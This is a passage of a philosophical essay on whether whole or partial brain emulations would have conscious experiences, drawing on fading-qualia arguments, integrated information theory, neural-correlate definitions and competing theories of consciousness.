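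*How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2024) offers a reply that does not require Joe to have faded experiences. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game just is a certain pattern of activity across his brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because nobody can say exactly how many neurons a brain must contain. In the middle of the series, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has Dave's full, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so he is not mistaking a faded experience, such as pale pink, for a vivid one. It is also not true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

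Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, Dave's experience would have to end at a particular neuron. Mogensen compares this to rewriting a sentence about bright yellow socks, pressing less hard on the pencil each time. The writing grows fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until no sentence is left on the page.

If the surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information, a biological theory seems to imply that Joe loses his sight, keeps his other experiences and fails to notice. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of the brain that encode sight or sound produce experiences only as members of a larger, integrated pattern. He regards this as the greatest weakness of his reply. If the assumption is true, it counts against the visual cortex having experiences on its own (case B). If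 it is false because local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing, introspection could quite easily fail to match experience, which weakens Chalmers's argument in another way.

Mogensen concludes only that we should be less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious. That seems right. The replacement arguments show that denying the second premise has unwelcome consequences, but a careful opponent could accept them.

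### How fine the grain must be

Another objection is that the surgeons could never carry out the replacement. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) describes several versions. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that chips would inevitably change how the brain works, because neural activity also depends on metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing. If Dave's behaviour changed as a result, there would be less reason to think his experiences stayed the same.

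The philosopher Rosa Cao develops this objection with examples from physiology. Evolution built the brain's functions on top of one another, so each depends on many details of the underlying cells. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals between neurons but passes freely through cell membranes instead of crossing a synapse, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth adds a 2023 finding that some spikes, besides signalling to other cells, help protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

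Chalmers replies to such objections that his principle applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation, so it remains true even if silicon cannot share it. But the principle implies that a computer emulation would have experiences only if some computer can share that organisation.

A better answer for proponents of emulation is that a full emulation avoids some of the difficulties of a half-replaced brain. A chip among living neurons would have to sense real nitric oxide, but an emulation would represent the gas as numbers too and could calculate its concentration at many points in the modelled tissue. Seth doubts that this would be feasible even with a simulated gas. If he is right, his objection concerns the computing resources required. Cao's examples show that the relevant organisation may be finer than a wiring diagram, but not that anything besides organisation matters.

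Emulation still requires a level below which detail can be ignored, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of scale separation from the first section. Seth describes a way to test this assumption, using measures of "causal closure". A level of description is causally closed if intervening on finer details can determine nothing beyond what interventions at that level can. Engineers design computers so that software has this property, but there was no evolutionary pressure for the brain to have it. If no level above molecules is even approximately closed, an emulator would have to model molecules.

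Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. If so, perfect closure is probably unnecessary. But Shiu's simplified fly model is far from meeting even this weaker standard, so someone who accepts all three premises still has no reason to think that it has a fly's experiences.

### Life, chemistry and energy

The objections about grain concern details that affect what the brain does. On some biological views, an emulation could lack experience even if it copied every such detail.

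Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth links emotions, which feel good or bad, to this regulation. He then argues that regulation extends down to the level of single cells, because each neuron constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains its boundary, which a computer does not do. He concludes that what a living system does cannot be separated from what it is.

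A functionalist can accept most of this and add the missing regulation to the emulation. Case A already includes a virtual body, and its builders could also model how cells use energy and repair themselves. The modelled repair would not rebuild any physical part of the computer. But *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that such a physical difference does not by itself show that biology is necessary, because a simulated process may still perform a similar function. Seth gives good reason to think that feelings evolved to serve living bodies. The claim that only a living body can have them is less well supported, and Seth does not present his case as a proof.

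Block's view is more open to other materials. In the 2025 article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, he distinguishes a computational role from whatever fills it. According to the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block takes seriously the possibility that consciousness requires the biological mechanisms beneath the brain's computations. Sean Carroll, host of Mindscape, understands Block to allow that different chemical reactions could support consciousness if they carried out the same sort of physiology.

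Functionalists can reply that these mechanisms have causal roles, which a finer emulation could copy. Block anticipates this reply and argues that at some lower level the mechanisms are no longer computational. The cases of Dave and Joe then become relevant again. If the lowest mechanisms affect what a person thinks and notices, the emulation should include them. If they do not, a person could lose all experience along with these mechanisms and still have the same beliefs about their own mind.

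A third biological objection, from the philosopher Paul Thagard, is that real information processing always needs energy, and the energy it needs depends on the material, so thinking cannot be independent of its substrate. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) summarises a related proposal that the brain does compute, but mixes discrete and continuous processes, has no clean division between software and hardware, and is constrained by metabolism. Seth discusses a similar idea, mortal computation. Ordinary computers use energy to correct errors so that the same program gives the same result on any machine. Brains use too little energy to work this way, so any computations they perform are probably tied to the particular brain.

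These arguments help explain why brains are organised as they are, and they may mean that an emulation would use far more power than a brain. But an emulation could copy the organisation that energy scarcity produced, including how neurons behave when they run short of energy. To show that the copy lacked experience, a critic would need a further reason to think that experience depends on the energy use itself.

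### Simulated storms and real causes

Even if organisation is all that matters, a computer might only describe the brain's organisation without having it. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* argues that even if functionalism is true, a digital program may not be able to have the right causal relations. Searle's best-known objection to the third premise is that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet and, by analogy, a simulated brain would have no experiences.

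Some simulations are instances of what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, and a chess program really plays a version of chess. A simulated storm is not a storm, because storms partly consist of water and wind, which a computer lacks. The comparison with storms cannot settle whether a simulated mind would have experiences, because the dispute is about whether minds are more like storms or more like calculations. Seth accepts that a good enough simulation may count as real intelligence, because intelligence concerns what a system does. But he thinks a simulation would be guaranteed to have experience only if computation is enough for experience.

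The objection becomes more precise if we look at how one simulated neuron affects another. In a conventional computer, each simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory. When neuron j fires, the processor reads j's numbers and changes neuron i's. This is real physical causation, because if j's numbers had been different, i's would have changed differently. But the influence passes through a processor that also handles every other neuron, while in a brain it passes through a synapse between the two cells.

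Chalmers thinks it makes no difference to experience if simulated neurons affect one another indirectly, through a processor. He extends the fading argument to a case in which tiny people replace the neurons, then gradually take over one another's jobs until one person does all the work, using written records of each neuron's state. This is roughly how a single processor runs an emulation. He argues that if each step preserves the causal relations, it also preserves the experiences, which belong to the whole system rather than to the person inside it.

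Critics have also argued that "implementing a computation" is too loose a notion. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop argues that if running the right computation produced experience in a machine, experience would have to be everywhere, because under a generous enough interpretation almost any changing object, even a bucket of water, goes through states that match the steps of a program. Chalmers and others reply that a system must not only match one sequence of steps but also be such that it would have done the right thing had its inputs been different, which is true of a properly programmed computer but not of the bucket. Replay arguments, such as the one in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), challenge this reply on the grounds that it is unclear how unused alternatives could affect an experience.

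Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, objects that voltages in a computer stand for something only if someone outside can decode them, whereas experience already contains meaningful information about the world. He accepts that if the brain were only a neural computer, it could not be conscious either. A functionalist can reply that a state gets its meaning from its causes and effects, so nobody needs to decode it. That reply is easiest to make for an emulation with a body, such as case A, because its states respond to things and guide action.

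### Integrated information theory

The theory that most clearly rejects the third premise also explains why the indirect route might matter. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others, identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole. It measures this power by a quantity called Φ (phi). In outline, the calculation has five steps:

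1. Choose a set of physical elements, such as neurons or transistors, in their present state.
2. Work out how much that state reveals about the set's own previous and next states.
3. Divide the set into two parts, replace the signals between them with noise, and see how much of this information disappears.
4. Repeat this for every possible division. Φ is the loss from the division that does the least damage.
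5. Compare overlapping sets, at every scale of space and time. Only the set with the highest Φ has experiences.

Two switches can illustrate the idea with an early, simpler form of the measure, which covers only information about the past. Each switch is on or off, so the pair has four possible states. Suppose that at each step, each switch copies the other's last position. The pair's present state then shows which of the four states came before, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If noise replaces the signals between the switches, neither switch's state gives any information about its own past, so all 2 bits depend on the connection. If each switch copies its own last position instead, the pair's state still gives 2 bits, but separating the switches loses none of that information, so the integrated information is zero.

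Φ is also zero for any network whose signals travel in only one direction. The later parts never affect the earlier ones, so the network never acts on itself as a whole.

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply integrated information theory to a computer that simulates a human brain in detail. They look for Φ in the computer's physical components, not in the simulated neurons. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so they expect the hardware to split into many tiny sets, each with very little Φ. Changing the program changes the voltages but not this physical layout. The theory would therefore give much the same result for a computer running a brain emulation as for one running a spreadsheet, however accurate the emulation was. They compare the emulation to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer.

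The verdict is an expectation, because nobody can calculate Φ for a real computer or brain. A set of n elements can be divided in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is already more than 500 million for 30 elements. The theory also leaves room for artificial consciousness, since a chip whose physical parts affected one another as densely as neurons do could have a high Φ. It is therefore consistent with the second premise in a sense, because consciousness depends on causal organisation, but only the organisation of the hardware is relevant.

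The best-known criticism of the theory is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. A recurrent network contains loops through which its parts repeatedly affect one another. For any fixed number of time steps, an engineer can "unfold" it into a network without loops, for example by making a new copy of the neurons for each step. The unfolded network gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but its Φ is zero, so according to the theory it is not conscious, even though the original may be. Scientists learn about experience from what subjects say and do, and they could not tell the two networks apart this way because the outputs are the same. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or beyond scientific testing.

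Defenders of the theory can reply that scientists should test it on human brains, where they have good reason to trust reports, and then extend it to stranger systems. The unfolding argument also threatens the second premise, so functionalists should be careful with it. If only inputs and outputs could count as evidence, there would be no scientific ground for preferring an emulation to a simulation, or for saying that internal organisation matters at all.

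The fading qualia argument may serve functionalists better. Suppose surgeons replaced Dave's neurons, a few at a time, with simulated ones running on a conventional computer. According to integrated information theory, his experience would shrink or disappear, but he would go on describing it as vivid. Supporters of the theory have to accept that this could happen, and the objections to Chalmers showed that they can do so without contradiction.

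### If only one premise fails

If a premise fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Campero and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by strength. Some count against the idea that computation determines consciousness but leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious. Others point to practical obstacles, and only the strongest would, if correct, make digital consciousness impossible.

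If the first premise fails, so does the second, which depends on it. If experience could vary independently of the physical brain, no copy would be guaranteed to have experiences, not even one made of living cells.

If only the second premise fails, a computer can copy the brain's organisation, but that does not guarantee the same experiences. What the emulation would experience, if anything, depends on what else is needed. If it is life, an emulation on an ordinary computer has no experiences. If it is a property that affects only the quality of experience, the emulation might still feel something, though perhaps not what the original felt. This possibility deserves attention because functionalism is not a majority view among philosophers. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that only about a third of respondents to a 2020 survey accepted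 it, and notes that some views that reject functionalism still allow conscious machines.

If only the third premise fails, whether an emulation has experiences depends on its hardware. A model of a mouse in pain might feel nothing on a conventional computer, while a machine whose physical parts interacted as the mouse's neurons do would suffer. Researchers could not tell the two cases apart by reading the model's code or watching its output.

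Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that part of a brain would have experiences. The principle of organisational invariance applies to a system and a copy of that system. To conclude from it that an emulated visual cortex would see, we would also need to know that a living visual cortex would see when cut off from the rest of the brain and given the same signals.

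## What it means for part of a brain to be sufficient for an experience

Neuroscientists sometimes describe activity in one brain area as sufficient for an experience, such as seeing a face. They nearly always mean that it is sufficient when the rest of the brain is present and working normally. A partial emulation leaves out the rest of the brain, so the claim does not imply that an emulation of that area alone would see faces.

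### Chalmers's definition

The most widely used definition comes from *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, by Chalmers (2000). A neural correlate of consciousness is a minimal neural system N whose states map onto states of consciousness, each state of N being sufficient, under conditions C, for the corresponding conscious state. For a state n of N and its matching experience e:

if C holds and N is in state n, the subject has experience e

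No smaller part of N may satisfy the same rule.

The "system" could be a single area, a type of cell found all over the cortex, or a loop of activity between distant regions.

"Sufficient" means that n guarantees e. Chalmers does not require n to be necessary for e, because a brain could contain two systems that can each produce pain. This guarantee comes from the laws of nature, not from logic. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* notes that "sufficient" has several relevant senses with different implications. A law about living neurons would not by itself cover a computer copy of them, so extending the claim to an emulation also requires the premises about causal organisation from the previous section.

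"Minimal" excludes the whole brain, which is sufficient for every experience its owner has, but knowing this teaches a researcher nothing about any of them. If experience depends on the brain, each experience must have at least one minimal system, because one could in principle keep removing parts until removing any more would end the experience. This argument doesn't limit how large a minimal system could be.

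Conditions C specify the range of cases in which n must bring e with it. Chalmers considers several ranges:

| Cases included | Result |
|---|---|
| Every possible case, even N cut off from the brain | Hardly any small system qualifies |
| A normal brain in ordinary surroundings | Too many systems qualify, perhaps even the retina |
| The same, plus unusual inputs | Some early visual areas drop out |
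| The same, plus limited direct stimulation of the brain | Researchers can separate an area from those that feed it |
| The same, plus brain damage | The right damage could rule out almost any candidate |

Chalmers tentatively chooses the fourth, which allows unusual inputs and limited stimulation but no damage or other change to the brain's architecture. Extracting N removes the rest of the brain, which is the most extreme damage possible. Chalmers thinks that N would probably not produce the experience on its own, but that it could still be the correlate in an intact brain. Researchers could therefore find every neural correlate in his sense and still not know how much of the brain an emulator has to copy.

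### Being conscious and seeing something in particular

Chalmers also distinguishes the correlate of being conscious at all from the correlate of a particular content, such as a horizontal line. Correlates of overall states, such as waking and dreaming, fall between the two. He thinks it plausible that overall states depend on the thalamus or its exchanges with the cortex, and that contents depend on the cortex.

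Many experiments look for neural activity that corresponds to the contents of experience, often using binocular rivalry. An experimenter shows each eye a different image, and the viewer sees first one and then the other, although the images do not change. Nikos Logothetis and others trained monkeys to report which image they saw while electrodes recorded from their neurons. *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (Noë and Thompson, 2004) reports that 22% of the recorded neurons in the motion area MT, or V5, changed their firing with the monkey's report. Half of these fired when the monkey saw their preferred direction of motion, and the other half fired when that direction was shown but not seen. The closest match between firing and what the monkey saw was in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system.

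These experiments cannot find everything an experience requires. Suppose that seeing a face requires activity in regions X and F, while seeing a house requires X and H. Comparing the two will reveal F and H but not X, which is active both times. As Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020) point out in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, such a comparison shows only that F is sufficient in someone who is awake and has an otherwise intact brain. Storm, Klink and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness*, warn that the method is correlational and can pick up activity that merely precedes or follows the experience, so even F may not be part of the experience itself.

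### The face area in a bottle

The best-known candidate for F is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe. It becomes more active when people see or imagine a face, and during rivalry between a face and a house, its activity follows what the person sees. Yet in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block writes that he has never heard anyone claim that a face area "kept alive in a bottle" would see faces, or experience anything at all. In *Two neural correlates of consciousness* (2005), he makes the same point about the motion area, even if the bottle also contains the primary visual cortex, with which the motion area exchanges signals.

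Block distinguishes two kinds of neural basis, following an idea that he and Chalmers adapt from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. The total neural basis of an experience is sufficient for it on its own. The core neural basis is the part of the total that distinguishes the experience from others, such as seeing a face from seeing a house. The face area is a candidate for the core neural basis of seeing a face, but extracting that experience would require the total neural basis.

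Block calls the rest of the total basis "enabling conditions", a term Klein and colleagues find ambiguous. An enabling condition might only switch the core on. If so, a face area in a dish would produce an experience of a face once a current switched it on, which Block denies. Or an enabling condition might work together with the core, as oxygen works with the striking of a match to produce a flame. This second reading fits Block's denial, but it also means that enabling conditions contribute as much to the experience as the core does.

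Nobody has done the experiment in Block's example, and a face area in a bottle could not report the result, so the example shows only what people expect. Isolating the area also takes away its inputs, its usual chemical surroundings, the regions active alongside it and every region that used its output. An emulator could restore some of these, so the expectation that an isolated face area would have no visual experience is only weak evidence about an emulated one with realistic inputs.

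### A network of four units

A toy network can separate these possibilities. It has four units, each either on or off:

- W is on while the network is awake.
- L turns on when W is on and the left eye detects a flash.
- R does the same for the right eye.
- V, the voice, turns on and reports a flash whenever L or R is on.

Suppose, for illustration, that when the network is awake, it sees a flash if and only if L or R is on. A set of units is sufficient for seeing the flash if the network sees it in every permitted case in which all the units in the set are on. The four units form 15 sets to check, from single units to all four together.

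If nobody interferes, all 15 sets except W alone are sufficient. The minimal sets are L, R and V. V is sufficient because it never turns on unless L or R does. If an experimenter may also switch on L, R or V directly while W stays on, V can be on without the network seeing a flash. Only the 12 sets that contain L or R are then sufficient. L alone and R alone are both minimal sets, so neither unit is necessary.

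So far, W has always been on. What happens without it depends on why it matters:

| What W does | Sufficient sets once W may be off | Minimal sets |
|---|---|---|
| It only supplies the signal that lets L and R turn on | 12 | L; R |
| Its own activity is part of the experience | 6 | W with L; W with R |

Suppose L is extracted from the brain. With no input it stays off, and nothing sees a flash. If surrogate input replaces the signals from W and the eye, L behaves just as it did before. If W only supplied input to L, then L alone now sees a flash. If W was part of the experience, L alone sees nothing, even though its activity is the same in both cases. In that case, keeping W with L restores the experience.

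A third possibility is that the network sees a flash only if the signal from L or R reaches V. In that case, surrogate input could not make up for the loss of V, because L would still have nothing to receive its output. Chalmers raises the same possibility for real brains, suggesting that a correlate may support experience largely by making information available to other systems. This matters for case B, the mouse visual cortex running on recorded signals, because nothing receives its output.

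### From sufficient in place to sufficient alone

The argument for extraction takes the following form:

1. In an intact, awake brain, whenever N is in state n, the subject has experience e.
2. Researchers can cut N off and use surrogate input to put it in state n.
3. Therefore, N on its own has experience e.

The conclusion does not follow. Striking a match is sufficient to light it in ordinary air, but not in a vacuum, even if the stroke is exactly the same. The argument also needs the premise that the rest of the brain matters to e only through its effect on N's state.

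This premise does not follow from functionalism, because a copy of N would have only the experiences that N itself has, and the first step is about the experiences of the whole subject. A person's face area may help that person see a face without seeing anything itself, just as L may help the network see a flash.

There are still good reasons to accept the further premise for some parts of the nervous system, starting with the eye. The vision scientists Davida Teller and E. N. Pugh, quoted by Noë and Thompson, argued that the neurons directly responsible for seeing cannot be in the retina, because stimulating later neurons in the right way would presumably produce the same experience without it. Magnetic stimulation experiments cited by Block give this some support. Pulses to the visual cortex made people see brief flashes, and pulses to the motion area made the flashes move. Artificial signals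 therefore replaced a signal from the eye, though the rest of each person's brain was intact.

Much of the brain's chemistry may be replaceable in the same way. Block separates causal conditions, which bring an experience about, from constitutive conditions, which are part of what it is. His example of a causal condition is blood flow. An emulation needs no blood as long as its neurons behave as if they had a supply. If everything outside N is only a causal condition, like the retina or blood flow, an emulator could leave it out and imitate its effects. A later section considers the harder question of whether recordings could do this for missing brain regions.

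Block thinks activity in the upper brainstem is more plausibly constitutive. If he is right, feeding the cortex a perfect copy of the brainstem's signals would be like replacing W with a surrogate when W's own activity is part of seeing the flash.

### Finding out whether the surroundings are part of the experience

One test is to hold N's state fixed while changing something in its surroundings. If the experience changes, the surroundings affect it in some way other than through N. In practice, almost any change to a neighbouring region also changes N.

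An experiment by Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh illustrates the difficulty. They used magnetic pulses to the motion area to make people see moving flashes, and pulses to the primary visual cortex to make them see stationary flashes in the same place. When the pulse to the primary visual cortex came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the pulse to the motion area, the flashes looked mostly stationary. Block takes this as evidence that seeing motion requires a loop from the motion area to the primary visual cortex and back. If so, the primary visual cortex does more than pass on signals from the eye. But it might still matter only because of the signals it returns to the motion area, which an emulator could imitate. To rule this out, the experimenters would have had to disrupt the primary visual cortex while keeping the motion area's activity unchanged.

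An emulator could easily do this by fixing the state of every neuron in N and deleting a neighbour, but it would be hard to tell whether the experience had changed. In the toy network, an experimenter can switch W off and force L on. V then produces a report of a flash, whether W only supplied input or was part of the experience.

People may also have an experience that they don't report. Block describes G.K., a patient with a brain injury who can identify an object on his left only if there is no competing object on his right. When G.K. says he sees no face on the left, the face area of his brain is almost as active as when he reports one. He may be seeing a face without knowing it. Alternatively, the face area may be only part of the core, or the core may be complete but something else in the total basis may be missing. He would report no face in all three cases.

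Block proposes finding the total basis of an experience by asking what one could remove from a normal brain while keeping the experience. He suggests that one could remove the areas that make experiences available for reasoning and report, and he cites a study of monkeys. Researchers removed frontal, parietal and upper temporal areas from one hemisphere, left its visual system intact, and disconnected visual input to the other hemisphere. The monkeys stopped responding to what was in front of them, at least temporarily. But when the hemisphere's emotional system was intact, they moved their eyes and heads as if exploring by sight, whereas monkeys without a primary visual cortex stare fixedly. These movements may be evidence of visual experience, but an animal might make them without seeing anything, and the operation left far more of the brain in place than a partial emulation might include.

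No single experiment of this kind is likely to settle whether a region is part of an experience. The best available evidence would be repeated findings that changing the region alters the experience in specific ways that the region's known effects on N cannot explain. Even this evidence would depend on a well-supported theory of when reports are accurate.

### Criticism of the search for correlates

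Klein and colleagues think the search for parts of the brain sufficient for an experience assumes too simple a picture of consciousness. The effect of activity in one area may depend on what else the person is experiencing, or differ between waking and dreaming. They compare the simple picture to Lite-Brite, a toy in which coloured pegs fit into a light box. Each peg makes its own dot of colour, whatever the other pegs do, and one bulb lights them all alike. If experiences worked like this, an emulator could produce a single experience by keeping only the equivalent of one peg and the bulb.

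Klein and colleagues compare neural correlates to genes. Biologists label some stretches of fruit-fly DNA by eye colour without expecting any of them to produce a coloured eye alone. The label means that eye colour changes when that stretch changes and the rest of the genome stays the same. Klein and colleagues therefore want researchers to look for "difference-makers", things that change an experience when someone intervenes on them. This describes the results of the rivalry experiments more accurately, and it avoids suggesting that a difference-making area could produce the experience alone.

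Noë and Thompson's more radical criticism is that no known neural system has content that matches the content of an experience. They also doubt that every experience has a minimal neural basis. In reply to related arguments, Chalmers says that the contents of experience guide speech and action, so the brain must represent them at some level of abstraction. But he accepts that there may be no single area that does so, and that the correlate may be a more global system. If so, an emulation could leave out little of the brain.

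Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, accepts that a correlate need only be sufficient but criticizes Chalmers's definition on other grounds. Read literally, the definition identifies a system that *can* be in the right state, so an animal could have a correlate of pain without ever feeling pain. The same distinction applies to an emulation, where storing a model of a pain circuit is different from running it in the state sufficient for pain.

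Fink's second objection has moral consequences. If several neural states are each sufficient for pain, a laboratory could not conclude that its model feels no pain just because it left out the best-known correlate.

Fink proposes that researchers look instead for a feature shared by all and only the neural events that are sufficient for a given type of experience. Someone who knew that feature could check whether a brain region still had it after extraction. Researchers don't agree on what the feature is, and Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, list several competing requirements for what should count as a correlate. Even if researchers identified the feature in brains, its absence from a computer might not rule out experience there, because Fink's proposal leaves open the possibility that things other than neurons could produce experiences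 in some other way.

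## The smallest system each theory of consciousness would accept

Theories of consciousness disagree about what makes a neural event sufficient for an experience, but each gives a rough idea of how little of a brain an emulator could keep. One can list a theory's conditions, work out the smallest system that meets them, and ask whether that system would still meet them outside the brain. The answers range from two neurons to a large part of the cortex and thalamus.

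Some of this variation arises because the theories explain different things. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) says that global neuronal workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available for report, while integrated information theory tries to explain why any physical system has experiences at all. Storm and colleagues add that supporters of workspace theory typically deny that experience is anything beyond this availability. For those supporters, if a system met the theory's conditions, there would be no further question about whether it felt anything.

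### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors for tasks such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, which work quickly and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. In the version that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed, the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, which are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex.

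Information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying rise in activity across many regions. A stimulus too weak to notice causes only brief activity in specialised areas. A stronger stimulus triggers ignition after about 250 milliseconds. The workspace has a small capacity, so one item can keep another out.

Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that a conscious machine would have to be able to select information and use it flexibly (global availability), and to gather information about itself and reason with it (self-monitoring). The smallest system that meets these conditions would therefore contain a workspace, a few processors that receive its broadcasts, and some model of its own states, though the conditions set no minimum number of processors.

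The visual cortex is a set of specialised processors, so case B, the mouse visual cortex running on recorded signals, would see nothing. An emulator could probably omit the processors for hearing or speech. It would still have to keep the long-range network and enough processors to use it, so the part extracted from a human brain would be large.

It may also be impossible to separate the workspace from the rest of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache discuss a study of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers found internal representations that the model could report and use in many tasks. Removing the most active of these impaired flexible reasoning, but most basic abilities survived. The representations were patterns of activity across units that also carried other information. If the brain's workspace took this form, nobody could isolate it by choosing which neurons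 to keep. Dehaene and Naccache think evolution probably favoured dedicated workspace cells, but note that recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint at overlapping codes.

### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed a theory with much weaker conditions. In his theory, experience begins with recurrent processing, in which later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones. When light reaches the eye, a first sweep of signals runs from the primary visual cortex to later areas within 100 to 200 milliseconds. Lamme considers this sweep unconscious, even when it reaches the motor areas and makes someone hit a tennis ball.

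Storm and colleagues explain that if these exchanges stay within the visual areas, the theory implies that the person has an experience but cannot report it, because the information does not reach working memory. Reports require wider exchanges that include the frontal cortex. An isolated visual cortex could keep its local loops, so case B might see without being able to use or report what it saw. If recurrence alone is enough, the smallest system is two neurons that affect each other.

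However, some recurrent processing continues in dreamless sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Lamme suggests that experience may also require plasticity, because recurrent activity can meet the conditions under which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. This would matter for an emulation that fixed the strength of every synapse to save computing time. The emulation might have no visual experience if experience required the synapses to change, but fixing them would do no harm if experience required only the kind of activity that would normally change them.

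### Higher-order theories

On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. A visual cortex could represent red, but there would be no experience of red unless another process represented the system as seeing red. The smallest system would therefore have two parts, one for the original state and one that represents the system as being in it.

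Versions of the theory differ about what the monitoring part contains. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes versions in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience from versions in which it only makes content in the visual areas conscious. If the prefrontal cortex supplies the content, an emulator might be able to replace the visual cortex with surrogate input to the prefrontal cortex. Otherwise, it would need both the visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex.

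The visual cortex in case B would see nothing unless it included its own monitor. The isolated pain circuits in case C would likewise feel no pain by themselves, but they might if a circuit were added that represented the system as being in pain. A researcher who added such a circuit to let the model report pain could therefore cause the suffering they were trying to detect.

### Integrated information theory and the exclusion rule

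Two switches that copy each other already have some Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, so a conscious system could be very small. Many overlapping parts of a brain will also have some Φ, and the theory uses a rule called exclusion to choose between them. A set of elements S has experiences only if it has some Φ and:

Φ(S) > Φ(T) for every other set T that shares an element with S

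Suppose, using invented numbers, that the back of someone's cortex has a Φ of 10, the visual areas within it have 6, and the whole brain has 3. A larger set can have a lower Φ because the weakest link within a set limits its Φ. In the intact brain, only the back of the cortex would have experiences. The visual areas would have none of their own, because they overlap with a set whose Φ is higher.

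Suppose a surgeon cuts out the visual areas and keeps them alive in the same state, with their Φ still at 6. They no longer belong to a larger set with a higher value, so they now have experiences. If the rest of the back of the cortex still has enough Φ of its own, it may also have experiences, and the operation would have turned one subject into two. Removing a region outside the original set might not affect the experiences at all, if the neurons inside kept working as before.

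Exclusion therefore means that a region's role in an intact brain doesn't show whether it would have experiences in isolation, or how rich they would be. A region without experiences of its own could gain them when it is cut out, and a region that contributed to a rich experience could have a much poorer one alone.

Supporters of the theory expect the back of the human cortex to have high Φ because its neurons form dense, grid-like networks with many loops. They expect the cerebellum to have little, even though it has a huge number of neurons, because its circuits are modular and signals in them travel mostly one way. Storm and colleagues also report that, according to the theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience because it could have fired. Deleting every neuron that stayed silent during a run of an emulation would leave the activity unchanged, but the theory implies that it could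 change the experience.

The theory does not require sensory input, movement or report. Living visual cortex could therefore have experiences in isolation if its chemistry kept it in a suitable state, but an emulation of it on a conventional computer could not.

### Midbrain and bodily-regulation theories

Björn Merker and Mark Solms give the upper brainstem the central role in consciousness. Merker argues that it brings together the animal's needs, its surroundings and its possible actions. Solms connects feeling to the regulation of bodily needs. On views like these, the smallest system might contain the upper brainstem, signals about the state of the body, and some way of acting on them.

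Such a system could omit most of the brain, but it might still need a body. Case B would probably not see anything, because the visual cortex has no regulatory role. Case C would be a more serious candidate if its pain circuits included the relevant parts of the brainstem, but its small program would also have to supply something like a body whose condition could improve or worsen.

If Seth is right that only living systems can be conscious, even a complete emulation of the brainstem and body might feel nothing. Aru, Larkum and Shine take a similar possibility seriously in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (2023).

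### Dendritic integration theory

Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum have also helped develop a theory about layer 5 pyramidal neurons, which are large excitatory cells in a deep layer of the cortex. Each has two main compartments. The basal dendrites, branches near the cell body, receive information that originates in the outside world. The apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the cortex, receive signals from within the brain, such as predictions and memories.

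When both kinds of input arrive together, the cell can fire a rapid burst of spikes, especially if a further signal from the higher-order thalamus couples the compartments. Signals can then pass through loops between cortical areas and between the cortex and thalamus. Aru and colleagues point out that various anaesthetics uncouple the compartments, although the cells can still fire. This would explain how consciousness could disappear while the connectome stayed the same.

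One such neuron would not be enough, because the theory also requires integration across the wider system. The smallest system would include enough of these cells, joined in loops with each other and with the higher-order thalamus. Case B includes the cells but replaces the thalamus with a recording. The recording could couple the compartments, but it could not complete a loop, because it would not respond to the cortex. Extracting the visual cortex together with the parts of the thalamus it exchanges signals with would be more promising.

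The theory also affects how detailed an emulation would need to be. Shiu's fly model treats every neuron as a single point with one voltage, so it could not represent the coupling between two compartments of a neuron. An emulation of a mammal's cortex at that level of detail might reproduce the wiring but leave out the mechanism that, according to the theory, separates a conscious brain from an anaesthetised one.

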